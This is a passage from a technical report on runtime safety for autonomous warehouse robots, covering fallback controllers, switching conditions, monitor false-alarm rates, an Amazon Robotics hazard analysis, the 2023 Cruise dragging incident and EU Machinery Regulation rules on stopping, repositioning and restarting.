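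In a well-documented case from May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unreliable controller in this case was a human, and the fallback was a single predefined manoeuvre. AMR designers have an easier task because their machine can simply stop.

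The protection works only to the extent that it is independent of the planner. If both use the same camera, steam can obscure the view of both, and if both run on the same computer, one crash disables both. Some hardware addresses the risk of a shared crash. The chipmaker NVIDIA says its IGX Thor computing module contains a safety processor that has its own power, clocks and connections and is physically isolated from the main processors.

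Hobbs and colleagues also describe a failure monitor, which keeps the protection from acting on stale or faulty data, and an interlock monitor, which blocks a manoeuvre that would itself cause harm. For instance, an AMR docked with a conveyor should not back away abruptly while a pallet is halfway across.

#### Giving control back

If the planner regains control as soon as the danger condition clears, the robot may repeatedly brake and accelerate. Braking shortens the distance it needs to stop, which clears the condition, and the planner then accelerates again. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 design therefore keeps the fallback in control for a minimum time. In other systems the fallback latches, keeping control until a separate release condition holds, such as a person's decision after assessing the problem.

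Latching makes sense when the cause lies in the model. The fallback can bring the robot back to a safe speed and position, but that doesn't show the model now works. If steam or new lighting caused the error, the planner may repeat it a few seconds later.

### The switching condition

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives the condition for step 3 and proves it with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. With this report's symbols, the learned planner may keep control only while

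s > v²/(2a) + K·v/a + (c/a + 1) · (c·t²/2 + t·(v + K))

Here, s is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, v is the robot's speed, and a is its guaranteed braking deceleration. K is the highest speed at which a person might approach, and t is the longest time that can pass before the fallback takes effect. The planner might accelerate the robot during that time, so c is the greatest acceleration it can command.

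The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the person walks while the robot brakes. The last term covers how far both move during t, plus the extra braking that any added speed requires.

At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, the example robot can't accelerate further, so c is zero. With a = 1.5 m/s², t = 0.1 s and K = 1.6 m/s, the required space is 0.75 + 1.60 + 0.31 = 2.66 m, the same as in the protective field calculation.

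At 1 m/s, the same formula gives a required distance of 1.66 m if the safety controller prevents the planner from accelerating, and 1.84 m if the planner can still accelerate at 1 m/s². Enforcing the speed limit in the safety controller, rather than relying on the planner to follow it, therefore reduces the required distance by 18 cm.

The reaction time t should also include the monitor's delay. If the monitor checks every 50 ms, a danger can arise just after a check, which raises t to 0.15 s and the required space to 2.82 m. Learned monitors can be slower. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes one for robot packing tasks that takes 180–200 ms per check. With 200 ms added to the original reaction time, the example robot would need 3.28 m.

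The proof guarantees only that the robot has stopped before any contact, so a person may still walk into it. It assumes that the measured distance s is correct, the brakes perform as specified and nobody approaches faster than K. If no sensor detects the person, s is wrong and the condition offers no protection.

### A test with injected faults

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot with the same top speed as the example robot. The delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would on a pavement. The fallback was a simple geometric rule that steers towards a point a short way ahead on the path, with one version set to 1.0 m/s and another to 1.5 m/s.

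Before any driving, the team computed the positions and headings from which each version could return to the path without leaving the 1 m band. This took about 100 minutes per version on a laptop. On board, the monitor only had to compare the predicted state with the stored results. Over 81,749 cycles of 50 ms each, the monitor took 0.028 ms per cycle on average and 4.13 ms at most.

In an idealised simulation, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Looking one cycle ahead was enough to keep every run within 1 m. They then injected faults while the real robot drove in circles. The table adds up their results for three curvatures and three fallback set-ups (each version alone and both together).

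| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The one-cycle look-ahead was enough in the idealised simulation but failed badly on the real robot. It had also failed in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, where the largest deviations ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 m. The equations behind the proof left out wheel slip, motor delay and acceleration limits, so the real robot recovered more slowly than the model predicted. All three violations at 0.50 s occurred with both fallback versions available, when the system switched directly to the faster one. A second fallback can help, but it adds another switching decision that may go wrong.

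The team also trained a neural network on recordings of manual driving and let it drive the robot. In three runs on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 s, the fallback intervened three times, for at most 1.05 s, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path. The paper reports no comparison runs without the fallback, so some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. It mentions a single-cycle false alarm on the circular track, after the software had replanned the path, but gives no false-alarm rate.

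These results are good evidence that a switch can contain bad steering on a real machine. They provide little evidence about bad perception, because the robot did not have to detect people and the monitor relied on the robot's own position estimate.

### Slowing down, using fewer sensors, stopping

Many faults reduce what a robot can detect but leave some detection working. The switching condition then gives a speed limit. If the example robot can detect people reliably only up to 2 m away, it may drive at just under 1.2 m/s. The limit falls to 0.6 m/s at 1 m and 0.27 m/s at 0.5 m. If no trustworthy detection remains, the robot has to stop, because it could hit someone at any speed.

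Continuing with the remaining sensors also carries a risk. If the monitor rejects the camera model's output and the robot relies on its laser scanner, it still stops for legs at shin height but loses whatever protection the camera gave against raised forks and staircases. The fallback mode should therefore exclude routes where only the camera covers a hazard, and a robot already on such a route should stop. Designers can identify these routes in advance by listing the hazards and the sensors that detect each one.

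Graded responses also make early warnings more useful. A weak sign of trouble may justify slowing to half speed for a few seconds, even when it would not justify stopping and blocking an aisle. If the sign disappears, the robot has lost little time, and if it grows stronger, the robot is already moving slowly and needs less room to stop.

### Missed faults and needless stops

A monitor with a low threshold catches more faults but also stops healthy robots. The right balance depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 system with lift doors. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Lift doors can reopen needlessly many times a day, but they must not close on a person.

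Stopping is usually safe for an AMR, as it is for a lift but not for an aircraft. Frequent needless stops still do harm. People walk into the aisle to see what is wrong, and staff learn to dismiss alarms, as they probably did at the Washington bottling plant because of the plastic strips.

Even a small false-alarm rate can produce many needless alarms across a fleet. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) sets alarm thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from normal runs, so roughly one normal run in twenty will trigger an alarm. A robot that makes 300 runs a day would have 15 needless alarms, and a fleet of 40 would have 600. At a rate of 0.5%, the fleet would still have 60 a day. The threshold can also be imprecise. The paper's real-robot test used only ten normal runs to set it, and the 95th percentile of ten values depends almost entirely on the highest one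 or two.

Most alarms will be false if real faults are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 has a real fault and the monitor catches 90% of them. Over 100,000 runs, it raises 90 correct alarms. If its false-alarm rate is 0.5%, it also raises about 500 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, fewer than 2% are correct.

#### How well current monitors work

The published tests mostly involve walking robots and robot arms, so they are only indirect evidence for goods-carrying AMRs. Munn and colleagues' monitor detected 89% of anomalies across 78 trials on humanoid hardware. Their strict limit of 0.5% false alarms per episode applied to the simulated tests.

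In *RoboMonitor*'s real-world trials, a robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered by itself from 13 of them. No false alarm triggered a recovery in 40 trials, but that is too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 7% per trial.

General-purpose out-of-distribution detectors do worse. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares five of them on a learned controller for robot arms, using balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares, the failures and the successes that a detector classifies correctly, and guessing scores 0.5. The five detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on familiar tasks and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new ones. One reached 0.63 to 0.78 on a real arm. A detector of this kind still needs to be tested on the faults that matter for the robot it is added to.

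A correct alarm can also come too late. The humanoid monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) predicted every fall, on average 0.58 s before the torso reached the ground under the strongest pushes. That may be enough for a humanoid to brace itself. The example robot needs 1.1 s to stop, so with 0.58 s of warning it would still be moving at about 0.8 m/s on impact. *RESCUE* (2026) proposes evaluating a monitor together with its response, and counting an alarm as useful only if an effective response is still available and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The *RESCUE* experiments ran only in simulation.

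### The Amazon Robotics analysis of March 2026

In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026), Gianpiero Negri, who heads the robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, analyses in unusual detail how AI functions on a warehouse robot can fail. Negri uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that looks for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation, whether or not a component has failed.

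His baseline robot carries goods and shelving pods around the clock among people, usually at 1.5–2.0 m/s. It has a 360° laser scanner with a range of 25 m and a forward-facing depth camera, each delivering 30 measurements a second. A neural network combines their data. The local safety logic has only two states, normal operation and emergency stop. He assumes that the baseline robot cannot detect unfamiliar inputs or gradual drift, adapt its speed to the risk, show the operator how well the AI is working, or ensure that safety commands arrive.

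The analysis sets three constraints. The robot must always stay farther from people than its braking distance. It must drive no faster than 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. It must also stay out of restricted zones while remaining able to move in normal operation.

The speed limits fit the switching condition well. With the example robot's brakes and reaction time, stopping for an approaching person takes 1.66 m at 1.0 m/s and 0.83 m at 0.5 m/s. But to slow to 1.0 m/s by the time a walking person is 2 m away, the robot must detect them at about 3.3 m. The braking-distance constraint is too weak if it covers only braking, because it then ignores the robot's reaction time and the person's movement.

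#### Nine unsafe commands and nine ways they arise

Negri lists nine unsafe control actions. The stop command may not come at all, may come late because the AI takes 150 ms, or may last too long because the model has misclassified an object. The robot may also resume too early, with a person still 0.8 m away, because the AI's confidence has recovered. It may fail to slow down near a person, or slow only to 1.5 m/s where the limit is 1.0 m/s. The planner may not reroute when an outdated map leads into a restricted zone. The AI's picture of the surroundings may be late, based on a position more than 0.2 m off, or it may be wrong but have high confidence because the input is unfamiliar.

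The analysis then gives nine selected scenarios that could lead to these actions.

| What happens | Figures | Why the robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A passing robot blocks the scanner's view and a person steps into the gap | 67 ms blind spot | The AI's picture shows nobody there |
| Staff wear yellow vests that don't match the training data | None given | No component has failed |
| The scanner's signal weakens | Signal-to-noise ratio falls from 35 to 18 dB | Accuracy falls without an alarm |
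| The lighting changes | 4,000 to 5,500 K; accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% in three months | Nothing detects the drift |
| The fleet grows | 50 robots in a system designed for 20; delay rises from 22 to 180 ms | No single part has failed |
| The scene is crowded | 15 people and 8 robots; total delay 116 ms | Each component is within its specification |
| Radio interference blocks an emergency-stop command | 2.4 GHz band | The robot has no sign that a command is missing |
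| Someone moves a stack of pallets | Position error above 0.2 m | Nothing triggers a new position search |
| A motion sensor drifts | 0.8° per second over four hours | Nothing cross-checks the sensors |

Few of these scenarios involve a broken part, and a heartbeat check would miss most of them. The figures differ widely in importance. At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels only 10 cm in 67 ms. The rise in delay from 22 to 180 ms is more serious, because the gap between the robot and a person walking towards it would shrink by another 49 cm. In the lighting scenario, the model's error rate more than quadruples, from 1.8% to 8.3%, while every component still works.

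The slides set a limit of 40 robots per zone, which is not fully consistent with their fleet scenario, where the system is designed for 20.

#### The response and the eight requirements

Negri proposes adding a software layer between the human operator and the navigation controller. He calls it a "Runtime Safety Supervisor", although it is not a supervisor in the legal sense. Its monitor tracks unfamiliar inputs, drift, delay and sensor health. A predictor estimates upcoming risks, and a decision engine selects the response.

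The slides describe a four-level response but name only three levels: a change of mode, a lower speed and an emergency stop. The fourth is presumably normal operation, since it also counts as a level in the baseline's "binary" response.

| Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|
| Stop command after detecting a person within braking distance | Within 100 ms in 95% of cases, never more than 150 ms |
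| Detection of hazards | At least 98% over 50,000 scenarios |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s or less within 2 s of unfamiliar input, drift or sensor degradation | A speed reduction after every injected fault |
| Detection of people when one type of sensor fails | At least 99% of such scenarios |
| Effective safety interventions | At least 95% successful, with new hazards in fewer than 2% |
| Confirmed delivery of safety commands | All within 50 ms |
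| Accurate position estimate | Error below 0.2 m in 99% of cases |
| Live safety indicators for the operator | Every event documented; investigation within 24 hours if an indicator worsens by more than 5% |

Negri assigns the stop time and the 98% detection rate to the baseline robot, and the other six requirements to the new layer. The layer therefore limits the damage when the person detector gets worse, but doesn't improve the detector itself.

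Some of the criteria are loose. A robot that has two seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s could hold 1.5 m/s for 1.33 s and then brake, travelling 2.67 m in total. The slowdown can therefore supplement a protective stop but not replace it. The required detection rate is also higher with a sensor missing than with all sensors working, which is odd, though the two figures refer to different sets of scenarios.

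All of this is a proposal, and the figures in the requirements are targets. The slides state that the architecture satisfies all eight requirements and that preliminary validation shows it is feasible, but they contain no test results. In March 2026 the analysis, design and simulation were still in progress, and a 30-day pilot with 10 robots and a six-month trial with 120 had not been scheduled. The analysis is most useful as a checklist of scenarios that other manufacturers can try on their own robots.

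### Why 98% detection is not a failure rate

A detection rate of 98% over 50,000 scenarios allows 1,000 misses. This rate counts misses per scenario, so it cannot be compared directly with the limits in ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, the main standards for safety-related control systems, which apply to dangerous failures per hour of operation.

To convert a detection rate into a rate of misses per hour, an engineer needs to know how often a miss would matter. Suppose the robot meets a person ten times an hour when only the model could prevent a collision. With 98% detection, it would miss someone every five hours on average. To reduce that to one miss in a million hours, the model could overlook only one person in ten million. If an independent scanner also covers those encounters, a miss matters only when the scanner fails too.

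The result also depends on the choice of scenarios. A test set full of difficult cases makes a detector look worse than it would in daily use, and an easy set makes it look better. A miss in a single image may not matter if the detector succeeds on the next image, 33 ms later, so the test has to specify what counts as a miss.

Misses are also systematic, whereas the hourly figures mainly describe hardware that fails at random. A model that overlooks yellow vests will overlook them on every robot in the fleet from the day the vests arrive. The miss rate averaged over a year may look acceptable even though the danger on that day is much higher.

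Field trials can't easily close the gap. A trial with no dangerous failures in n hours shows only, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Amazon's planned pilot would yield at most 7,200 robot-hours. The six-month trial would yield about 525,000, which could at best show a rate below one per 175,000 hours. Showing a rate below one per million hours would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, and the earlier hours might no longer count after a significant change to the model.

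### What the standards on AI and functional safety offer

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), it treats AI in safety-related functions as a question of whether the whole system performs safely, and one option it gives is to put non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

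On an AMR, this second arrangement is the familiar combination of a learned planner with a conventional scanner and safety controller as backup. It is much easier to justify because established methods cover the part that prevents collisions. If a learned detector triggers the protective stop, the manufacturer has to show that the detector is good enough, and all the difficulties with detection rates apply. Negri uses monitoring, redundant sensors and degraded modes to limit the consequences of a detector's errors, and cites TR 5469 in support of these measures.

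TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim conformity with it as it can with ISO 13849. A related document from 2024, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers the controllability of AI systems. Sharma and Pursiainen list its main topics as observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification that control works.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to go further. It is a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full international standard. Negri's March 2026 slides list it as "expected 2026". NVIDIA, which sells hardware for this market and says it leads the work on the document, calls it an emerging standard in an undated article. Neither source describes it as published, so manufacturers should check its status in the ISO catalogue before relying on it. Even after publication, it will not by itself give a presumption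 of conformity in the EU.

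## Safe positions, and moving a robot after it has stopped

An AMR's usual fallback is to brake on its current path. This works as long as the robot can stay where it stops, but it can't stay in a doorway during a fire alarm.

In such a case, section 3.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation allows a supervisor to move the robot to "a safe position and a safe state", but the Regulation defines neither term. In ordinary engineering use, a safe state is a condition of the robot, its load and its tools that creates no unacceptable risk, and a safe position is a place where the robot can stand without creating other risks. A robot that stands in front of an exit with its brake on and its deck lowered is in a safe state but not in a safe position. A robot in an empty bay may be in a safe position but still be in an unsafe state because a heavy load is slowly sinking on its leaking lift.

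Standstill means only that the robot has stopped travelling, so it guarantees neither.

Road-vehicle engineers also use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped condition an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term describes a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, agree that such a stop does not necessarily leave the car in a safe state. For an AMR, it is clearer to specify the state and the position separately, partly because different people know about them. A technician can check the brake and the deck, while the site manager knows which doors are fire exits.

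### Is stopping always safe?

Much of AMR design treats a stopped robot as a safe robot. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The robot stays where it stopped.
2. Nothing on it holds enough energy to hurt anyone.
3. Nobody needs the space it occupies.
4. Other vehicles can avoid it.
5. The stop leaves nobody in contact with it.

A robot stopped on a ramp may roll away if its motors are holding it and their power fails. On a 5% slope, gravity accelerates it at about 0.49 m/s². Even with friction slowing it by 0.2 m/s², the example robot would reach its top speed of 1.5 m/s after about 4 m. Section 1.3.9 requires the manufacturer to prevent such drift or make it harmless, and section 3.3.3 requires a parking device where one is needed for safety. Spring brakes will usually hold the robot in place, so it doesn't have to leave the ramp.

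A raised load stores energy even when the robot is stationary. A 500 kg load one metre above its resting height stores about 4,900 J, roughly six times the kinetic energy of a 700 kg loaded robot at full speed. Under section 1.2.6, a loss of power or of the network connection must not make the machine drop what it is holding. A mechanical lock on the deck prevents this. Lowering the deck automatically after every stop instead would be dangerous, because somebody may be crouching under it, as the man killed in Washington State probably was.

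A robot that stops in a fire exit takes up space that people may need to escape. If the exit is 1.2 m wide and the robot fills 0.8 m of it, people have to squeeze through a 0.4 m gap. Locked brakes stop a robot from rolling down a ramp, but in a fire exit they also prevent people from pushing it aside.

A robot that stops across a forklift route can be hit by a forklift, even if it is securely parked. Suppose a forklift travels at 3 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. It needs 4.5 m + 2.25 m = 6.75 m to stop. If the robot is standing 5 m beyond a blind corner, the forklift will hit it.

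The hardest case is a person trapped between the robot and a rack. The stop prevents a harder impact, but the brakes hold the robot against the person. Backing away may free them or drag a caught foot further under the chassis. Section 1.7.4.2 requires the instructions for use to cover the precautions and equipment for the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". On an AMR, the equipment should include a brake release that works without power. The Regulation also allows an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, but this provision is in section 1.2.4, which doesn't apply to travel. It could apply to a lifting deck that moves back a little after pinching a hand.

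These cases show that a stop may leave a problem for someone to solve, sometimes by moving the robot, but none of them is a reason to drive on instead of stopping.

### The argument against moving

There is also a good argument that any movement after an unexplained stop adds risk. If nobody knows why the robot stopped, the cause may still be present, and the robot would have to check that the way is clear using the same sensors that did not reveal the cause. People also walk up to a stopped robot to see what is wrong, so someone is more likely to be close to it. Waiting a few minutes usually does little harm, but a moving robot can run over someone's hand in a fraction of a second.

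The argument is weakest where waiting is itself dangerous, as in an evacuation or on a busy forklift route. It also doesn't apply to the many stops that have a known cause unrelated to a person. If the robot has a low battery or has lost its connection to the fleet manager, it can reasonably drive slowly to a better place using the sensors that still work. After a bumper contact, an unexplained jolt or the sudden disappearance of a person it was tracking, it should wait until someone has looked. The choice depends on whether the available evidence rules out contact with a person. Designers have to apply this test strictly, because software can misidentify the cause of a stop.

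### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On a road in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. A public filing by Cruise (2024) contains a law firm's investigation report and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both reports, so their judgements need some caution, but the timings come from the car's own data. Koopman combined the timelines from the two reports.

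| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect and see the car already pulling over |
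| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded mode, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

During the second movement the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's filing identifies the false finding of a side impact as the root cause of this movement. The software selected its response by type of collision. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the finding of a side impact led to a manoeuvre to the edge of the road. The software had lost accurate track of the pedestrian just before the impact, so it placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

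A map error contributed to the car leaving an acceptable stopping place to look for another. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that explained the collision. It also concluded that the software's failure to reliably recognize the pedestrian as a person did not contribute to the second movement, because the collision response treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. A better person classifier alone would not have prevented the dragging, because the software was wrong about where she was.

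A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The laser sensors had a poor view of the area next to the bodywork. The wheel-speed check, which was not designed to detect people, finally stopped the car. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m), according to Koopman.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote assistance centre before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The timeline supports this, since the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, while the remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened.

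According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise first described the second movement in an updated report on 3 November, a month after the collision. An incident log that ended at the first stop would have left out that movement, which was the most important part of this case.

### What applies to slower robots indoors

The taxi collision is only a partial guide to how severe an AMR collision would be. The example robot's top speed is less than a fifth of the taxi's speed at impact, and most AMRs are too low for an adult to end up entirely underneath. A foot, a hand or a sleeve can still get caught, and a 700 kg robot can crush a foot at walking pace or slower.

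The problem of a blind area close to the machine does apply to mobile robots. A safety scanner that measures at shin height can miss an arm or leg on the floor, so the protective field may become clear because a person has fallen. A clear field after a contact is therefore poor evidence that the person has left. The robot should block automatic repositioning after any sign of contact, even if its software classifies the cause as harmless.

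There is also less reason to move a stopped AMR than a stopped car before someone has checked the scene. Cruise designed the pull-over to get its cars out of active traffic, where other vehicles could hit a stationary car, whereas most warehouse aisles are less dangerous.

An AMR can also treat signs of unexpected resistance as a warning, such as a rise in motor current or a difference between wheel speeds. The taxi entered the degraded mode about four seconds after starting its second movement. A robot repositioning itself at 0.3 m/s would travel 1.2 m in that time. If it detected the resistance within 0.1 s, it would stop after a further 6 cm.

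### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Kröger and Brettin study the decision that follows the stop, for privately owned automated cars. They found that laws and standards describe in detail how a car reaches a minimal risk condition, but barely cover how it leaves that condition. Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave it only after the car's own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the car resumes driving. Neither rule covers what to do with a car that still has the fault and is standing in a bad place.

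Their preprint lists nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including a power failure, black ice and interference by passengers. The remote operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or "limp" it with reduced capabilities to a better place. The choice depends on why the car stopped and where. A car in a motorway lane has a stronger reason to move than one on the hard shoulder. Moving the car can also be dangerous, because the connection may fail halfway and leave it somewhere worse, the fault may make it swerve, or other drivers may have assumed that it would stay put. Moving an AMR carries a similar risk if people have started to walk round it or lean on it.

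Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons with scenario trees, in which yes-or-no questions lead from the cause of the stop to different outcomes. Many branches ended with the car temporarily back in traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system. They also warn that an operator may have to choose between staying in an unacceptable position and moving at an unacceptable risk. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and the paper's risk levels are only illustrative. The paper is therefore useful as a list of decisions, but it has no evidence of how well operators would make them.

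Their most practical suggestion is that a car should probably not drive automatically where it could not make an acceptable fallback stop. This is easier to apply in a warehouse than on public roads. The site manager can mark doorways and forklift crossings on the map as areas where robots may pass but not wait, and the planner can hold a robot back until there is room on the far side. A pedestrian may still make a robot stop in a doorway, so the site also needs a way to move it.

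### Three ways of repositioning

| Method | Who chooses the destination | Who controls the path | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drives itself to a refuge | The robot's software, from a prepared list | The robot | It may have misjudged why it stopped |
| A supervisor orders the move | The supervisor | The robot | The supervisor may overlook someone close to the chassis |
| A person steers | That person | That person | Steering takes time and a good view |

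A refuge is a place prepared for stopped robots. It should be level, clear of exits and vehicle routes, and large enough for people to walk around the robot. Its distance matters because a robot in fallback mode moves slowly. At 0.3 m/s it covers 18 m in a minute, so clearing every exit within a minute requires a refuge within 18 m of each exit, measured along the robot's path.

When a supervisor orders the move, the robot still finds its own way. Section 3.3 requires its control system to perform the safety functions by itself, even if the orders come from a remote supervisory function. Section 3.2.4 allows the supervisor to order the move only if they can see the relevant area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work. If a robot stopped because its safety scanner failed, someone therefore has to go to it.

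A working scanner can also prevent the move. If a robot has stopped so close to a rack that the rack is inside its protective field, the safety controller will block the drive. Someone on site may then have to switch the field off and move the robot with a hand control. Section 1.2.5 sets conditions for operating a machine with a protective device disabled. All other operating modes must be off, hazardous functions may run only while the person holds the control, the risk must be lower than usual, for example because the machine moves very slowly, and acting on the sensors must not trigger a hazardous function.

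#### Why a person who steers appears to be a driver

A person who continuously sets a robot's speed and direction from a desk fits the definition of a driver in section 3.1.1, which includes driving by remote control. A supervisor may give only "limited orders", which section 3.2.4 restricts to stopping the robot, starting it, and moving it to a safe position and state.

The better reading of section 3.2.4 is that remote steering makes the person a driver, at least until the official guidance on autonomous machines says otherwise. "Limited orders" would mean very little if it included continuous steering, and the person's decisions would replace the robot's own path planning. However, the section lets the supervisor "move" the robot without saying how, which leaves some room for a manufacturer to argue that a few seconds with a joystick might still count as supervision.

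The classification affects which requirements apply. Section 3.2.1 requires the driver to have enough visibility to operate the machine safely. Under section 3.3.3, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control. If the driver walks beside the robot, section 3.3.4 allows it to move only while they hold the control, at a speed that suits a person on foot. A manufacturer that adds a joystick to the supervisor's screen may therefore have to meet requirements that a "go to refuge" button would not trigger.

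Road law makes similar distinctions. Kröger and Brettin report that under German rules, the remote operator checks and accepts manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may move a car that cannot leave its stopping place by itself.

### A cautious manoeuvre while waiting for a person

A person who receives an alert needs time to understand the situation before ordering or steering anything. This problem is harder for ships, which drift when they stop unless their thrusters hold them in place. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on inland vessels suggesting that a takeover can last more than 20 s even in simplified scenarios. They tested a short manoeuvre for the ship to perform while the person takes over.

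After an alert, their software calculates several short paths that stay on open water and draws them, numbered, on the camera image. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, picks one path or commands the vessel to hold its position. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time, and the manoeuvre never changes the voyage plan.

The researchers compared the choices with human judgements of 40 harbour scenes, each containing a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or a warning sign. At least 11 people rated each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it.

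| Method | Acceptable choices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best model overall | 68% | 52–80% |
| Always steer furthest to starboard | 50% | 35–65% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% |

The intervals overlap, so 40 scenes give only moderate evidence that the model is better. The model also made an unacceptable choice in about a third of the scenes. The raters rejected holding position in more than half of the scenes, which weakens the argument that stopping is always safe. Every scene contained a hazard, however, so this figure doesn't describe normal operation.

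The model was better at describing a scene than at acting on it. The highest average score for scene understanding was 0.87 out of 1, as judged by another language model. Small, inconspicuous cues such as diver's flags caused most of the poor descriptions.

In ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated the chosen path at one knot, about 0.5 m/s. On average, the vessel was 0.3 m closer to the fire after 10 s and 3.5 m further away after a minute. In the worst case, it was still 0.9 m closer after a minute. Five runs on a real vessel showed that the sequence works, from the alert to the operator taking over. But the researchers triggered these alerts by hand, and the model they used took about 30 s to respond.

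The best-performing model in the scene test took about 16 s, during which the example robot would travel 24 m at full speed. A model this slow could only choose a move after the robot had stopped. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate. For AMRs, the most useful part of the design is the short list of moves that conventional software has already checked. The list always includes staying put, and a supervisor could choose from it too. Letting a learned model choose would require a success rate much higher than 68%, since an AMR can usually stand still without drifting into danger.

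### Checks before movement and conditions for restarting

Before a stopped robot moves, someone or something has to establish the following:

1. Nobody is touching the robot, underneath it or under its load.
2. The cause of the stop is known and will not make the move dangerous.
3. The brakes, steering and protective devices work.
4. The load is secure, and the deck or forks are in their travel position.
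5. The path is clear, and the destination is better than the present position.

The check for contact comes first because if someone is trapped, the move becomes a rescue, which people on site should direct. It is also the check that software does worst. A locking switch on the deck can confirm that the deck is down, and a brake test takes seconds, but a shin-height scanner cannot rule out a hand under the chassis.

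Section 1.2.3 requires a deliberate action on a control provided for the purpose before a machine restarts, whatever caused the stop. The same rule applies to a significant change in operating conditions, which plausibly includes a return from a slow fallback mode to full speed. The exception for hazard-free restarts in automatic mode lets an AMR continue by itself once a pedestrian has passed, but a manufacturer seems unlikely to be able to rely on it after a contact nobody has investigated.

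Section 1.2.2 requires that the operator can make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the control system prevents a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the section accepts a sound or light signal that gives people time to leave or to prevent the start, although a signal doesn't help someone whose foot is caught. For mobile machinery, section 3.3.1 allows this last option only for reversing. Read literally, section 3.3.1 doesn't let a manufacturer use a warning tone to justify driving forward into an area that neither a person nor the control system has checked.

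When the power or network returns after a site-wide failure, dozens of robots may be ready to resume at once while people who came to see what was wrong are standing among them. Section 1.2.6 prohibits an unexpected start in this situation, so each robot should check its surroundings again before moving, instead of carrying out the order it had when the connection failed.

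## Human override: which command prevails

A robot that has just restarted after a power failure may receive several conflicting orders at once. For example, the fleet manager might resend the delivery job while the supervisor orders the robot to a refuge and a technician beside it switches it to manual control. Only one can take effect, and the designer must decide in advance which one.

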